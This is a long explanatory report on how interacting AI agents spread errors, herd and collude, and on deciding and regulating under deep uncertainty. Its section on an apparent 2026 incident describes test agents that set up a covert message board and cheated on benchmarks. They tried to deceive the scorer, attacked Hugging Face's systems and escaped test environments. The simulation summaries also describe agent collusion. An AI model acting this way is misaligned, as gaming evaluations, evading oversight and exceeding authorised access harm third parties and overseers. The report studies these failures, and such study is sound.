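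The comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the result partly reflects models following planted instructions. Ross and colleagues ran each of these conditions only three times, in a market with one asset and no traders who adapted to exploit the others' mistakes. They argue that using models from more companies would not solve the problem. That follows from their comparison of pairs, but they never put different models in the same market.

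### Following the crowd

The traders could see the price but not how popular each choice was. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji et al., 2026) tests what happens when agents can see popularity. It adapts Music Lab, a well-known 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several parallel online markets. Some participants saw how often others in their market had downloaded each song. Songs that happened to get an early lead often became hits, and the hits differed from market to market.

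The new version used 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs, which the agents knew only from their titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four songs to recommend. For each model, the researchers created:

- one world of 1,440 agents that had no information about others' choices
- eight worlds of 720 agents that saw how many recommendations each song had received (weak influence)
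- eight worlds of 720 agents that saw these counts and a list with the most popular songs at the top (strong influence)

This makes 168,480 agents altogether. Each world used copies of a single model with different assigned ages, tastes and other characteristics.

To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in an influenced world, pᵢ, with its share in the independent world, qᵢ:

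D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is zero when the shares are the same. On average, it was about nine times as large for the models as for the people in Music Lab under weak influence, and four times as large under strong influence. These ratios exaggerate the difference, because D grows roughly with the square of a small shift in shares. A ninefold difference in D could mean the shares shifted about three times as far.

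Under strong influence, GPT-5 was close to the human result, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B had a D more than eight times as high. Models that reason at length before answering were generally less affected than those that answer directly. For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did.

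People also corrected early mistakes more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 influenced Music Lab markets, choices in the second half of the experiment were closer to the independent ranking than those in the first half. Some of the models' worlds moved toward the independent ranking and others moved away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Each world ended after 720 agents, so the models might have corrected their early mistakes in a longer run.

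The comparison with people is approximate. The people in Music Lab listened to songs, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics and considered exactly four songs. When the researchers let agents consider 12, herding decreased, but the general pattern remained. Hashemi and colleagues say someone needs to repeat the experiment with people under matching conditions.

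More capable models were less prone to herding. This need not contradict the finding about traders, because Ross and colleagues compared models that could not see one another's answers, while Hashemi and colleagues measured how agents reacted to the choices of others. The hospital could see both effects after an upgrade. A better model might copy fewer errors from other agents' records, which would reduce R, but make more of the same errors as the models in other hospitals, which would increase r.

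### Collusion, deference and a harmful minority

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a wider range of failures. They simulated 15 risks, each with fixed rules and a definition of failure set in advance. Across repeated trials, they kept the agents' roles, instructions and goals the same but changed features of the interaction, such as who could communicate with whom.

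In one simulation, agents acting for sellers kept prices high even without a separate channel for making an agreement. Telling agents to behave fairly or not to collude was often not enough unless the simulation's rules enforced it. In another simulation, several agents needed cheap computing time and could pay to move up the queue. Two of them could end up favouring each other while the rest waited.

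Group discussion could also override useful knowledge. The majority's view prevailed even when the moderating agent initially disagreed. When the researchers presented one agent as an authority, the others abandoned plans that met the required standards for whatever that agent preferred. Agents with fixed roles did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. They could follow clear instructions and adapt to very vague ones, but when instructions were partial, they adapted in ways that clashed with their roles.

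Huang and colleagues found these failures frequently across repeated trials, so the failures are not flukes. But the researchers built each simulation to examine a particular risk. How often agents collude in a market designed to allow collusion is therefore weak evidence of how often they collude in ordinary work.

Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WolfSociety*, tested how many harmful agents it takes to disrupt a group. Their simulated agents exchanged messages and traded for 30 days. A society counted as collapsed if harmful information spread widely and the market had a severe price distortion or shortage of trading. The chance of collapse reached 50 per cent with about five harmful agents in a society of 100, and with about 44 in a society of 2,000.

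The harmful share therefore fell from 4.7 to 2.2 per cent, while the number of harmful agents rose almost ninefold. These figures can support opposite conclusions about whether larger groups are more dangerous. If the proportion of harmful agents is fixed, for example because a few per cent of users misuse whatever agent they have, a larger society is more fragile. But a criminal who can run only 20 agents would do less damage in a larger society.

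When messages reached more agents, collapse became possible with a smaller harmful share, but making each agent more inclined to follow others had little effect on its own. This fits the calculation with ten and eleven readers, in which the number of connections matters as much as how readily each agent copies. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds for collapse, and while two of their three other scenarios had a similar sudden transition, the third never reached its threshold. The main pattern also appeared when simple rules controlled the agents, so we may learn more from it about networks and markets than about language models.

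### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test, agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart found a way to communicate and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

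*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a separate investigation by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

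Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

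Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which gave them a shared reason to cheat. They also influenced one another. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which recruited agents for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of success. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. If OpenAI had examined a few agents at random, it would probably have picked ones that never found the board and concluded that such behaviour was very rare, even though it was normal among agents that had found the board.

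It is harder to say how much the agents gained from cooperating. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time, but they would need further experiments to know how difficult those milestones were. The agents sometimes got in each other's way, and they never found a general method of deceiving the scorer during the period investigated.

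Staff had several chances to recognise the problem earlier. The table combines the two accounts above with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and finds cases of unauthorised internet access |
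| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents using a message board and decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Staff respond to an outage that the agents caused; their repairs also erase the message board |
| 8 July | After evaluations resume, agents set up another board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
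| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that there has been an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible |

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand the importance of the agents' communication. The engineer's warning before Three Mile Island also failed to reach the people who needed it. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report on the incident is that security controls that prevent, detect or limit an attack must be independent of one another.

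The investigation also had a problem with independence. The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records of agents' actions and reasoning, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that this model was one of those that took part in the attack. The researchers did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have. Wijk also said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that caution was needed because the model tended to accept the reasoning of the agents it was examining.

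OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the agents' earlier activity in training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also say OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked. The two August reports are therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but much weaker evidence of how the behaviour developed or whether anyone could have predicted it.

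OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which the company updates monthly, still described the incident in September as the most severe activity of its kind the company had found. According to the page, OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had used unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. A more secure barrier would make such strategies harder to carry out but would not stop the next model from trying them.

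### When incidents share a tester

The Indian Express mentions smaller incidents with agents at two other developers, Anthropic and Meta. Developers sometimes use the same outside evaluators, so one faulty test environment could cause incidents at several companies. Each company's incident therefore may not be separate evidence that AI agents in general are hard to contain.

One such evaluator is Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Even if separate, these incidents could share a cause with each other or with incidents elsewhere. An evaluator's involvement alone does not show that it caused an incident, because companies that test dangerous abilities will be present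 when such tests go wrong.

Investigators could compare the test environments and the instructions given to the agents, then run the same models in an environment built by a different organisation. If the problem disappeared, several incidents might all reflect one bad set-up. If it remained, the models would be a more likely cause. This would require developers to share details with one another, which they may be reluctant to do after an embarrassing failure.

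### From simulations to real systems

Several patterns from the simulations also appeared in the Hugging Face incident. Agents adopted goals from other agents, followed those that took charge and sometimes duplicated one another's work. This makes the simulations more believable, but it is a weak test of them because, with 15 kinds of failure to choose from, someone could find a match for almost any incident afterwards.

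The bigger difficulty is that researchers usually decide how the agents in a simulation can interact. The agents in the music experiment saw a list of recommendation counts, and the traders saw prices and comments. OpenAI's agents, however, built a communication channel that nobody had given them. An estimate of R based on the original setup would have been close to zero, because the agents were supposed to have no contact, and it would have been useless once they could communicate.

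GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than any OpenAI model in the trading or music experiments. If the trend in the music experiment continues, newer models will follow popularity counts less readily. But Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, direct communication and rewards for conforming could make models more likely to conform. The tasks in the Hugging Face incident were extremely hard, and the agents could talk to each other.

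That incident is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because it happened during a test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected it as unsafe, but this is the company's own assessment and applies only to products with those safeguards. Correlated behaviour has, however, caused trouble outside simulations. Ross and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules helped to briefly erase nearly $1 trillion in market value.

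Simulations are probably most useful for comparing arrangements of one system before anyone uses it. Before the hospital gives an eleventh agent access to its letters, it could connect that agent to a copy of the records, plant errors and count how many spread. It could then predict the total for the real system and check the prediction. If the prediction was badly wrong, the hospital would know that the simulation had left out an important interaction, such as staff correcting the errors or agents communicating by another route.

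### When interaction makes a group safer

Interaction can also remove errors. The supplier benefits from having 100 customers as long as their agents' errors are only weakly correlated. Language-model traders kept the simulated price closer to its fair value when they shared accurate information. In the society of 2,000 agents, the ordinary agents diluted the influence of a small, fixed number of harmful ones.

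A group can also have each agent reach its answer before seeing anyone else's. In the music experiment, whenever the researchers split agents that chose independently into two random groups, the groups produced almost the same ranking. The hospital could have two agents and a clinician each decide whether a drug list is right, record all three answers, and only then let them discuss any disagreement. This would prevent the first answer from swaying the others. It would not help if the agents made the same mistake for the same reason, or if all three relied on a record with a missing entry.

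Checking messages between agents can be even more effective, because it stops an error from multiplying. Suppose the hospitals have eleven readers for every output, so R is 0.99, and they install a check that catches half of the errors passed between agents. If every error has the same chance of being caught each time, R falls to 0.495 and the expected total falls from 100 to about 2.

But some errors may be much easier to catch than others. Suppose the check always catches wrong doses but never catches the listing of a drug that the ward has stopped, and the two errors are equally common. If the hospitals planted new errors of both kinds, they would again find that the check caught half. Wrong doses would no longer spread, but each listing of a stopped drug would still lead to an expected total of 100 errors, so the average would be about 50 instead of 2. To tell the two cases apart, the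 hospitals could send the errors that the check missed through it again. If it caught half of them, it would be working as hoped. If it caught none, the hospitals would need a different kind of check for those errors.

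## Deciding when probabilities cannot be given

The hospital can measure part of how its agents affect one another by planting errors and counting how many spread. But it has to decide whether to use a system before it has most of those measurements, and it may be impossible to predict how the system will behave after its next few updates. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Researchers have proposed several schemes for choosing a decision method based on what people know.

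### Simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous problems

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) develops guidance on how institutions should handle risk. IRGC (2017) distinguishes four kinds of risk problem.

| Kind | Source of difficulty | Example | Response | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Very little | Car accidents | Routine rules, such as compulsory seat belts | Regulators and industry experts |
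| Complex | Causes are hard to identify and measure | Failures that spread through electricity grids | Scientific models; safeguards that also withstand unforeseen events | The same, plus outside scientists |
| Uncertain | Data are missing or poor | Releasing new organisms before a full assessment | Precaution; better ability to recover from surprises | The same, plus people affected |
| Ambiguous | People judge the same risk differently | Genetically modified (GM) crops | Discussion of conflicting values | The same, plus the wider public |

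Most risks combine several of these difficulties, and the mix can change over time. "Complex" here means hard to analyse, whatever the reason. IRGC expects scientific research and expert work to be normally able to handle such problems. That seems optimistic for the hospital, where clinicians may have adapted to a new model before anyone finishes studying how they used the old one.

IRGC also sorts risks into three bands. An acceptable risk needs no reduction. A tolerable risk is worth taking for its benefits, but only with measures to reduce it. People should avoid an intolerable risk, because no measure would reduce it enough. The risk from the hospital's old typed letters would count as tolerable, because a pharmacist could have caught the errors easily. Countries can put the same risk in different bands. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, many countries suspended or phased out nuclear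 power while others continued to build plants.

### Six classes of risk

*Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) describes a finer scheme from a German government advisory council. It classifies risks by probability and damage, but also by how far the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how long it takes to appear, and whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefits. Risks that are extreme in similar ways form classes named after figures from Greek myth, such as Damocles, who had to eat beneath a sword hung by a thread, and Cassandra, whose accurate predictions nobody believed.

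| Class | Probability | Damage | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | Nuclear plants, dams | Scientific |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Earthquakes, new infectious diseases | Scientific, with some precaution |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Sudden, self-reinforcing climate change | Precautionary |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain, but widespread and lasting | Changes to the environment that people link to damage only after they have spread | Precautionary |
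| Cassandra | High | High, but delayed | Loss of biodiversity | Discussion |
| Medusa | Low | Low, but frightening | Electromagnetic fields | Discussion |

A scientific response includes reducing the worst possible damage and finding out how likely it is. A precautionary response includes developing substitutes and containing the hazard. Officials use discussion to try to make people take a Cassandra risk seriously, or to earn enough trust that people stop fearing a Medusa risk.

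The hospital's risks fall into more than one class, so a single label for the whole system would hide the differences between them. A faulty model update is closest to Cyclops, because the number of letters limits the damage but nobody knows how often such updates happen. Doctors' loss of practice at writing summaries looks more like Cassandra, because its effects are fairly predictable but appear only during an outage, so each department can ignore them.

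The two schemes disagree about the worst risks. Both use three bands, but Klinke and Renn want managers to move unacceptable risks into the normal band, where routine management is enough. Under the IRGC scheme, a risk that managers could move this way does not count as intolerable. The IRGC scheme also has no obvious place for a Cassandra risk, whose probability and damage are both well known. It is hard to get anyone to act on such a risk, and discussion may not help much if officials already understand the danger but would suffer politically for dealing with it.

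### Stirling's matrix

In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, Andy Stirling (2012) classifies situations by how confident people are about the probabilities and how confident they are about the outcomes, and he names each combination.

| | Outcomes are clear | Outcomes are unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities have a firm basis** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities have no firm basis** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

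Ordinary calculation suits only the top left cell. Under uncertainty, analysts can still compare scenarios and test how far a conclusion depends on each assumption. Under ambiguity, people disagree about what counts as harm, even after the event. Some opponents of GM crops worry about health, for example, and others about who owns the seeds. In the hospital, managers might see shorter letters as an improvement while family doctors see them as a loss of information, and measuring the error rate would not settle the disagreement.

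Ignorance means that important outcomes are missing from the list of possible outcomes. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had seemed harmless, so nobody had formally assessed that risk. Stirling suggests asking how easily society could reverse a choice, and whether it should support several technologies at once in case one turns out badly.

Stirling's "ambiguity" is narrower than IRGC's, which also covers disagreement about how likely harm is. IRGC reserves wide public involvement for ambiguous problems and warns that too much consultation can prevent any decision. Stirling, however, thinks the public has a role in all four cells, because even a routine risk calculation depends on choices about which harms to count and how to weigh them. He also treats the cells as descriptions of how people regard their knowledge, so two experts could reasonably put the same problem in different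 cells.

Stirling's best evidence against relying on a single calculation comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave narrow ranges or none, but results across the studies differed by several orders of magnitude. Stirling concludes that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between the cases studied. Even so, a minister who read only one study would not have known how widely the results varied.

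### One decision under different rules

Suppose the hospital can deploy an AI system on every ward, introduce it in stages, or not use it. The hospital does not know whether the harmful interactions will be mild, moderate or severe. The table shows the benefits minus the harms for each result, on a single scale where present practice is zero.

| Choice | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Worst result | Largest regret |
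|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 10 | 2 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| In stages | 6 | 4 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under maximin, the hospital would choose the option whose worst result is best, which is not deploying. Under minimax regret, it would choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. If interactions are mild, deploying everywhere is best, with a score of 10, and the regrets are 4 for deploying in stages and 10 for not deploying. If interactions are severe, not deploying is best, and the regrets are 8 for deploying in stages and 50 for deploying everywhere. The hospital would therefore deploy in stages, which has a maximum regret of 8.

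Neither rule uses probabilities, and each has an awkward consequence. Under maximin, the hospital would still do nothing even if the worst result of stages were −0.1 instead of −8, no matter how much patients might gain.

Adding an option that nobody wants can change the result of minimax regret. Suppose the hospital could train a team of letter writers to hire out to other hospitals whose AI systems fail. This option scores −8 if interactions are mild, −5 if they are moderate and 3 if they are severe. Its largest regret is 18, so the hospital would not choose it. But the best result in the severe case is now 3 instead of 0, which raises the largest regret for stages to 11. Doing nothing still has a largest regret of 10, so the hospital would now choose that.

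If the hospital is willing to assign probabilities, it can compare expected values. Let the chance of moderate interactions be 0.2 and the chance of severe ones be q, which leaves 0.8 − q for mild ones. Then

everywhere: 10 × (0.8 − q) + 2 × 0.2 − 50q = 8.4 − 60q

in stages: 6 × (0.8 − q) + 4 × 0.2 − 8q = 5.6 − 14q

Full deployment is best if q is below about 6 per cent, deploying in stages is best from there to 40 per cent, and doing nothing is best above that. The hospital therefore doesn't need an exact probability. Even if experts' estimates range from 10 to 35 per cent, they should all recommend deploying in stages.

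### Does every choice imply a probability?

Bayesians would say that the hospital cannot avoid probabilities by using another rule. If it deploys in stages, it acts as though q were between 6 and 40 per cent. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that people whose choices meet certain consistency conditions act as if they were maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. *Too much or too little information* points out that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty has no meaning in Savage's theory.

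The conditions are open to dispute. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Bayesians regard this as a mistake, while others think it is reasonable to prefer known odds.

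*Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises a more practical version of the Bayesian view, defended by the philosopher Dominic Roser. He argues that people should use poorly supported probabilities if they are the best available, so the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. He still thinks people should act with precaution.

Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but argues that they cannot combine these into one objective figure and that a precise result would give a false impression of confidence. His position is compatible with much of what Roser recommends, as long as the hospital shows the range of views.

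A useful check on either view is to work backwards from a decision to the probability it implies. If managers reject the system because of the danger of severe interactions, they should ask whether they think the chance of such interactions is above 40 per cent. If they don't, they may be more averse to large losses than the scores reflect, and the score of −50 may be too mild. But the scores may be as hard to defend as the probabilities.

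### Precaution and the risks of doing nothing

Precaution means acting against a possible harm before anyone knows how likely it is. *The Idea of Precaution* examines a demanding version, which imposes a duty to prevent the damage or keep it within permissible limits even if its probability is known only to be above zero. Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold note in *The Precautionary Principle* that national, EU and international law contain a range of related versions. IRGC describes a milder approach, in which people avoid irreversible decisions and strengthen their ability to cope with surprises.

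The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argued in *Laws of Fear* that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. Every option, including inaction, carries some risk, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids them all. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, a ban on a new drug may harm patients whom the drug would have cured.

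The hospital's table has this problem because present practice always scores zero, even though staff who typed letters by hand listed a stopped drug twenty times a year. Suppose those staff are about to retire, and letters will go out weeks late without a new system. If doing nothing then scores −10 in every column, maximin favours stages, whose worst result is −8. Which option is most precautionary therefore depends on how honestly the hospital describes the consequences of doing nothing.

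Sunstein's objection is much weaker against the milder approach, which would let the hospital introduce the system in stages and keep enough trained staff to reverse the change. He too supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

### When rare disasters dominate the average

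Expected value can itself favour strong precautions if extreme losses are likely enough. In a distribution with a heavy tail, the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Suppose the chance that a faulty update affects at least x patients is 1/x, up to the 20,000 who leave the hospital in a year. The expected number of patients affected is

1 + ln(20,000) ≈ 10.9

More than half of this, 6.3, comes from the 1 per cent of failures that affect at least 100 patients. If a hospital had recorded fifty failures, there would be a 60 per cent chance that none of them was that large. The average calculated from its records would then typically be about 4.7.

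Martin Weitzman (2009) made a stronger argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Scientists have to estimate from limited data how much warming a given rise in greenhouse gases will cause. They therefore don't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and this uncertainty makes the tail heavier. Weitzman also assumed that each further loss of income hurts more as people get poorer, and that this harm grows without limit as income approaches zero. If harm grows fast enough compared with the fall in probability, the expected loss is infinite, and society should in principle give up almost anything today to protect the future. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

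Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending. To get a finite answer, analysts have to assume a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, and he argued that the result might depend heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

William Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but his result holds only under restrictive conditions. The distribution's tail has to be heavy enough, and the harm has to grow without limit as income approaches zero. Nordhaus thought the second condition implausible because it implies that people would pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of catastrophe. Societies also learn over time and can take stronger action if warming turns out to be severe.

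Nordhaus seems right that an infinite expected loss is more a product of the formula than a guide to what to do. But the heavy tail is still a problem. The hospital's losses have an obvious limit, yet more than half of the expected harm came from failures that its records would probably not contain. Nordhaus's point about learning helps only if the harm appears slowly enough for someone to react.

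### Plans that can change

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out robust decision making, which starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, then change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

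Groves, Lempert and colleagues used this method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. The agency's existing plan did worst in futures where rainfall declined, less water soaked into the ground and imported supplies shrank. Managers could then discuss protections against that combination, such as saving more water early, without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

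The method still requires judgement about likelihood. Someone has to choose which futures to include, and counting the futures in which a plan fails treats them all as equally important. If the model leaves out an interaction, that interaction will be missing from all thousand futures.

With an adaptive plan, people decide in advance what to monitor and what to do if it changes. Britain's Environment Agency uses one, the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, to protect London from floods. The agency monitors things like sea level and the condition of flood defences. It also estimates how long each major improvement would take to plan and build, so that it can decide early enough to finish the work before the existing defences become inadequate. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can decide sooner.

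The hospital can set a trigger in the same way. Suppose it would have to stop using the system if clinicians missed half of the planted errors, and it needs two months to return to having staff write the letters. If the miss rate could rise by two percentage points a month, the hospital should act when the rate reaches 46 per cent. But 50 planted errors a month are too few to measure the rate that precisely, so the hospital would have to plant more or accept some false alarms. It would also need someone with the authority to act, because a warning achieves little if staff let the work continue, as they did at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

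A first stage can also act as a trigger, which makes stages more valuable than they appear in the table. Suppose the hospital expands the system only if interactions prove mild in the first stage, and this raises the score in the mild case from 6 to 9. The expected value of stages becomes 8 − 17q, and they beat full deployment once q is above about 1 per cent instead of 6 per cent. However, the first stage may be misleading. If half of the severe cases look mild at first and the hospital then loses the full 50, the expected value falls to 8 − 38q. If q is above 10 per cent, the hospital would do better to stay with the limited version, whatever the first stage seems to show.

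IRGC recommends planned adaptive regulation, which relies on scheduled reviews. Regulators decide when they will revise a rule, monitor its effects and pay for research that will inform the revision. American and European air-quality standards work this way, as does the European Medicines Agency's adaptive licensing of new drugs. A scheduled review doesn't depend on anyone spotting the right warning sign, but a fast-moving problem may develop before the review takes place.

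### Proposals for generative AI

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulators are wrong to base their rules on risk management, which requires some knowledge of the possible outcomes. Generative AI produces endlessly varied outputs and enters human systems that are poorly understood, so some harm will be impossible to foresee or prevent. Howell therefore wants rules for particular uses instead of general ones, along with better ways to compensate people after harm occurs. Howell considers insurance more constructive than rules that assume regulators know what could go wrong.

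Supporters of precaution start from the same ignorance but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The two sides disagree partly about whether it is worse to lose a useful technology or to allow irreparable harm. Compensation is a poor remedy for a death, though it is a reasonable one for a wrong bill.

New uses of AI are also hard to insure, because nobody has records for them like those that let Knight's insurer price fire cover. Insurers also rely on few customers claiming at once, but hundreds of hospitals that use the same model could all have a failure in the same week. It might also be hard to decide who should pay after a case like the potassium letter, in which every part worked as intended.

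Howell's argument also applies better to unforeseeable harms than to foreseeable ones. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, but the hospital could foresee that a discharge letter might list the wrong drug. It can reduce that risk in advance and use insurance to cover harms it did not foresee.

Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, prefer to keep binding safety standards and revise them often. In their view, adaptive governance is faster and more flexible than traditional AI governance and involves more people. They point out that legislators had to add provisions on general-purpose models partway through negotiations on the EU's AI Act because such models did not fit its original categories.

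Reuel and Undheim also criticise the Act for using a threshold of training computation to identify models that could cause systemic risk. Developers may find ways to build equally capable models with less computation. Reuel and Undheim suggest that the law could have specified criteria for triggering a review. They are mistaken that the final text has no provision for updating the threshold, because the Act allows the European Commission to amend it. Their concern still applies if the Commission uses that power too slowly.

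Reuel and Undheim acknowledge that adaptive governance could lead to shallow or insufficient oversight, leave companies unsure what the rules will be, and give industry too much influence over regulators. Industry influence is an especially serious danger because, as they also note, AI companies have most of the relevant expertise. Each revision gives those companies another chance to argue for weaker rules. Regulators could limit this by setting the triggers before anyone knows which company's product will reach them first.

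## What laws and company frameworks do about complex risk

Regulators have to decide what their rules apply to before they can revise them. A law can require a developer to test a model, a hospital to check the system it has built around the model, or a government to examine how well the country would cope if the system failed. The main frameworks for generative AI differ in what they cover, whether assessors must consider interactions, who decides that a risk is acceptable, and what triggers a new assessment.

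### Two definitions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines risk by how likely harm is and how serious it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). Novelli and colleagues' matrix uses the same two quantities.

"Systemic risk" usually means a risk that disruption will spread through a system and impair much of it. The EU AI Act defines the term more narrowly. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

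Suppose AI agents at a hundred hospitals copy errors from one another's records until nobody can trust any of the records. This is a systemic risk in the usual sense, but it may not be one under the Act, because older and cheaper models could cause the same failure if enough of them were connected.

The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which could cover some hospital software. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a proposal to postpone these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The EU adopted a postponement in July 2026.

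### What the Code of Practice makes developers consider

The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they do. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

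A developer that signs the Code identifies the systemic risks from a model, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The safety chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", but developers should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

Interactions are prominent in the first step. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes models "colluding" with other AI systems, poor coordination or conflict between them, the level of human oversight, and the vulnerability of the surroundings. Developers also consider whether one risk could set off others.

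Interactions are less prominent in the Code's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must set risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". Other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, are optional. A developer could therefore identify collusion between agents as a source of risk and then base its decision mainly on what one model can do. The developer must also judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, but the Code has no formula for combining the separate risks.

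Developers must do a full assessment before they release a model. They must reassess it if they have reason to think that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because:

- the model has gained abilities or tools
- people are using it, or building it into other systems, in a materially different way
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one

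They must also update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These triggers would catch many model updates but would be less likely to catch gradual drift, because a developer has no event to respond to when clinicians read a little faster each month. The developer probably also would not hear about it if the hospitals let one more agent read every record.

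### The first test of enforcement

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

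The first big test came from incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments, including the attack on Hugging Face. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. They also said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

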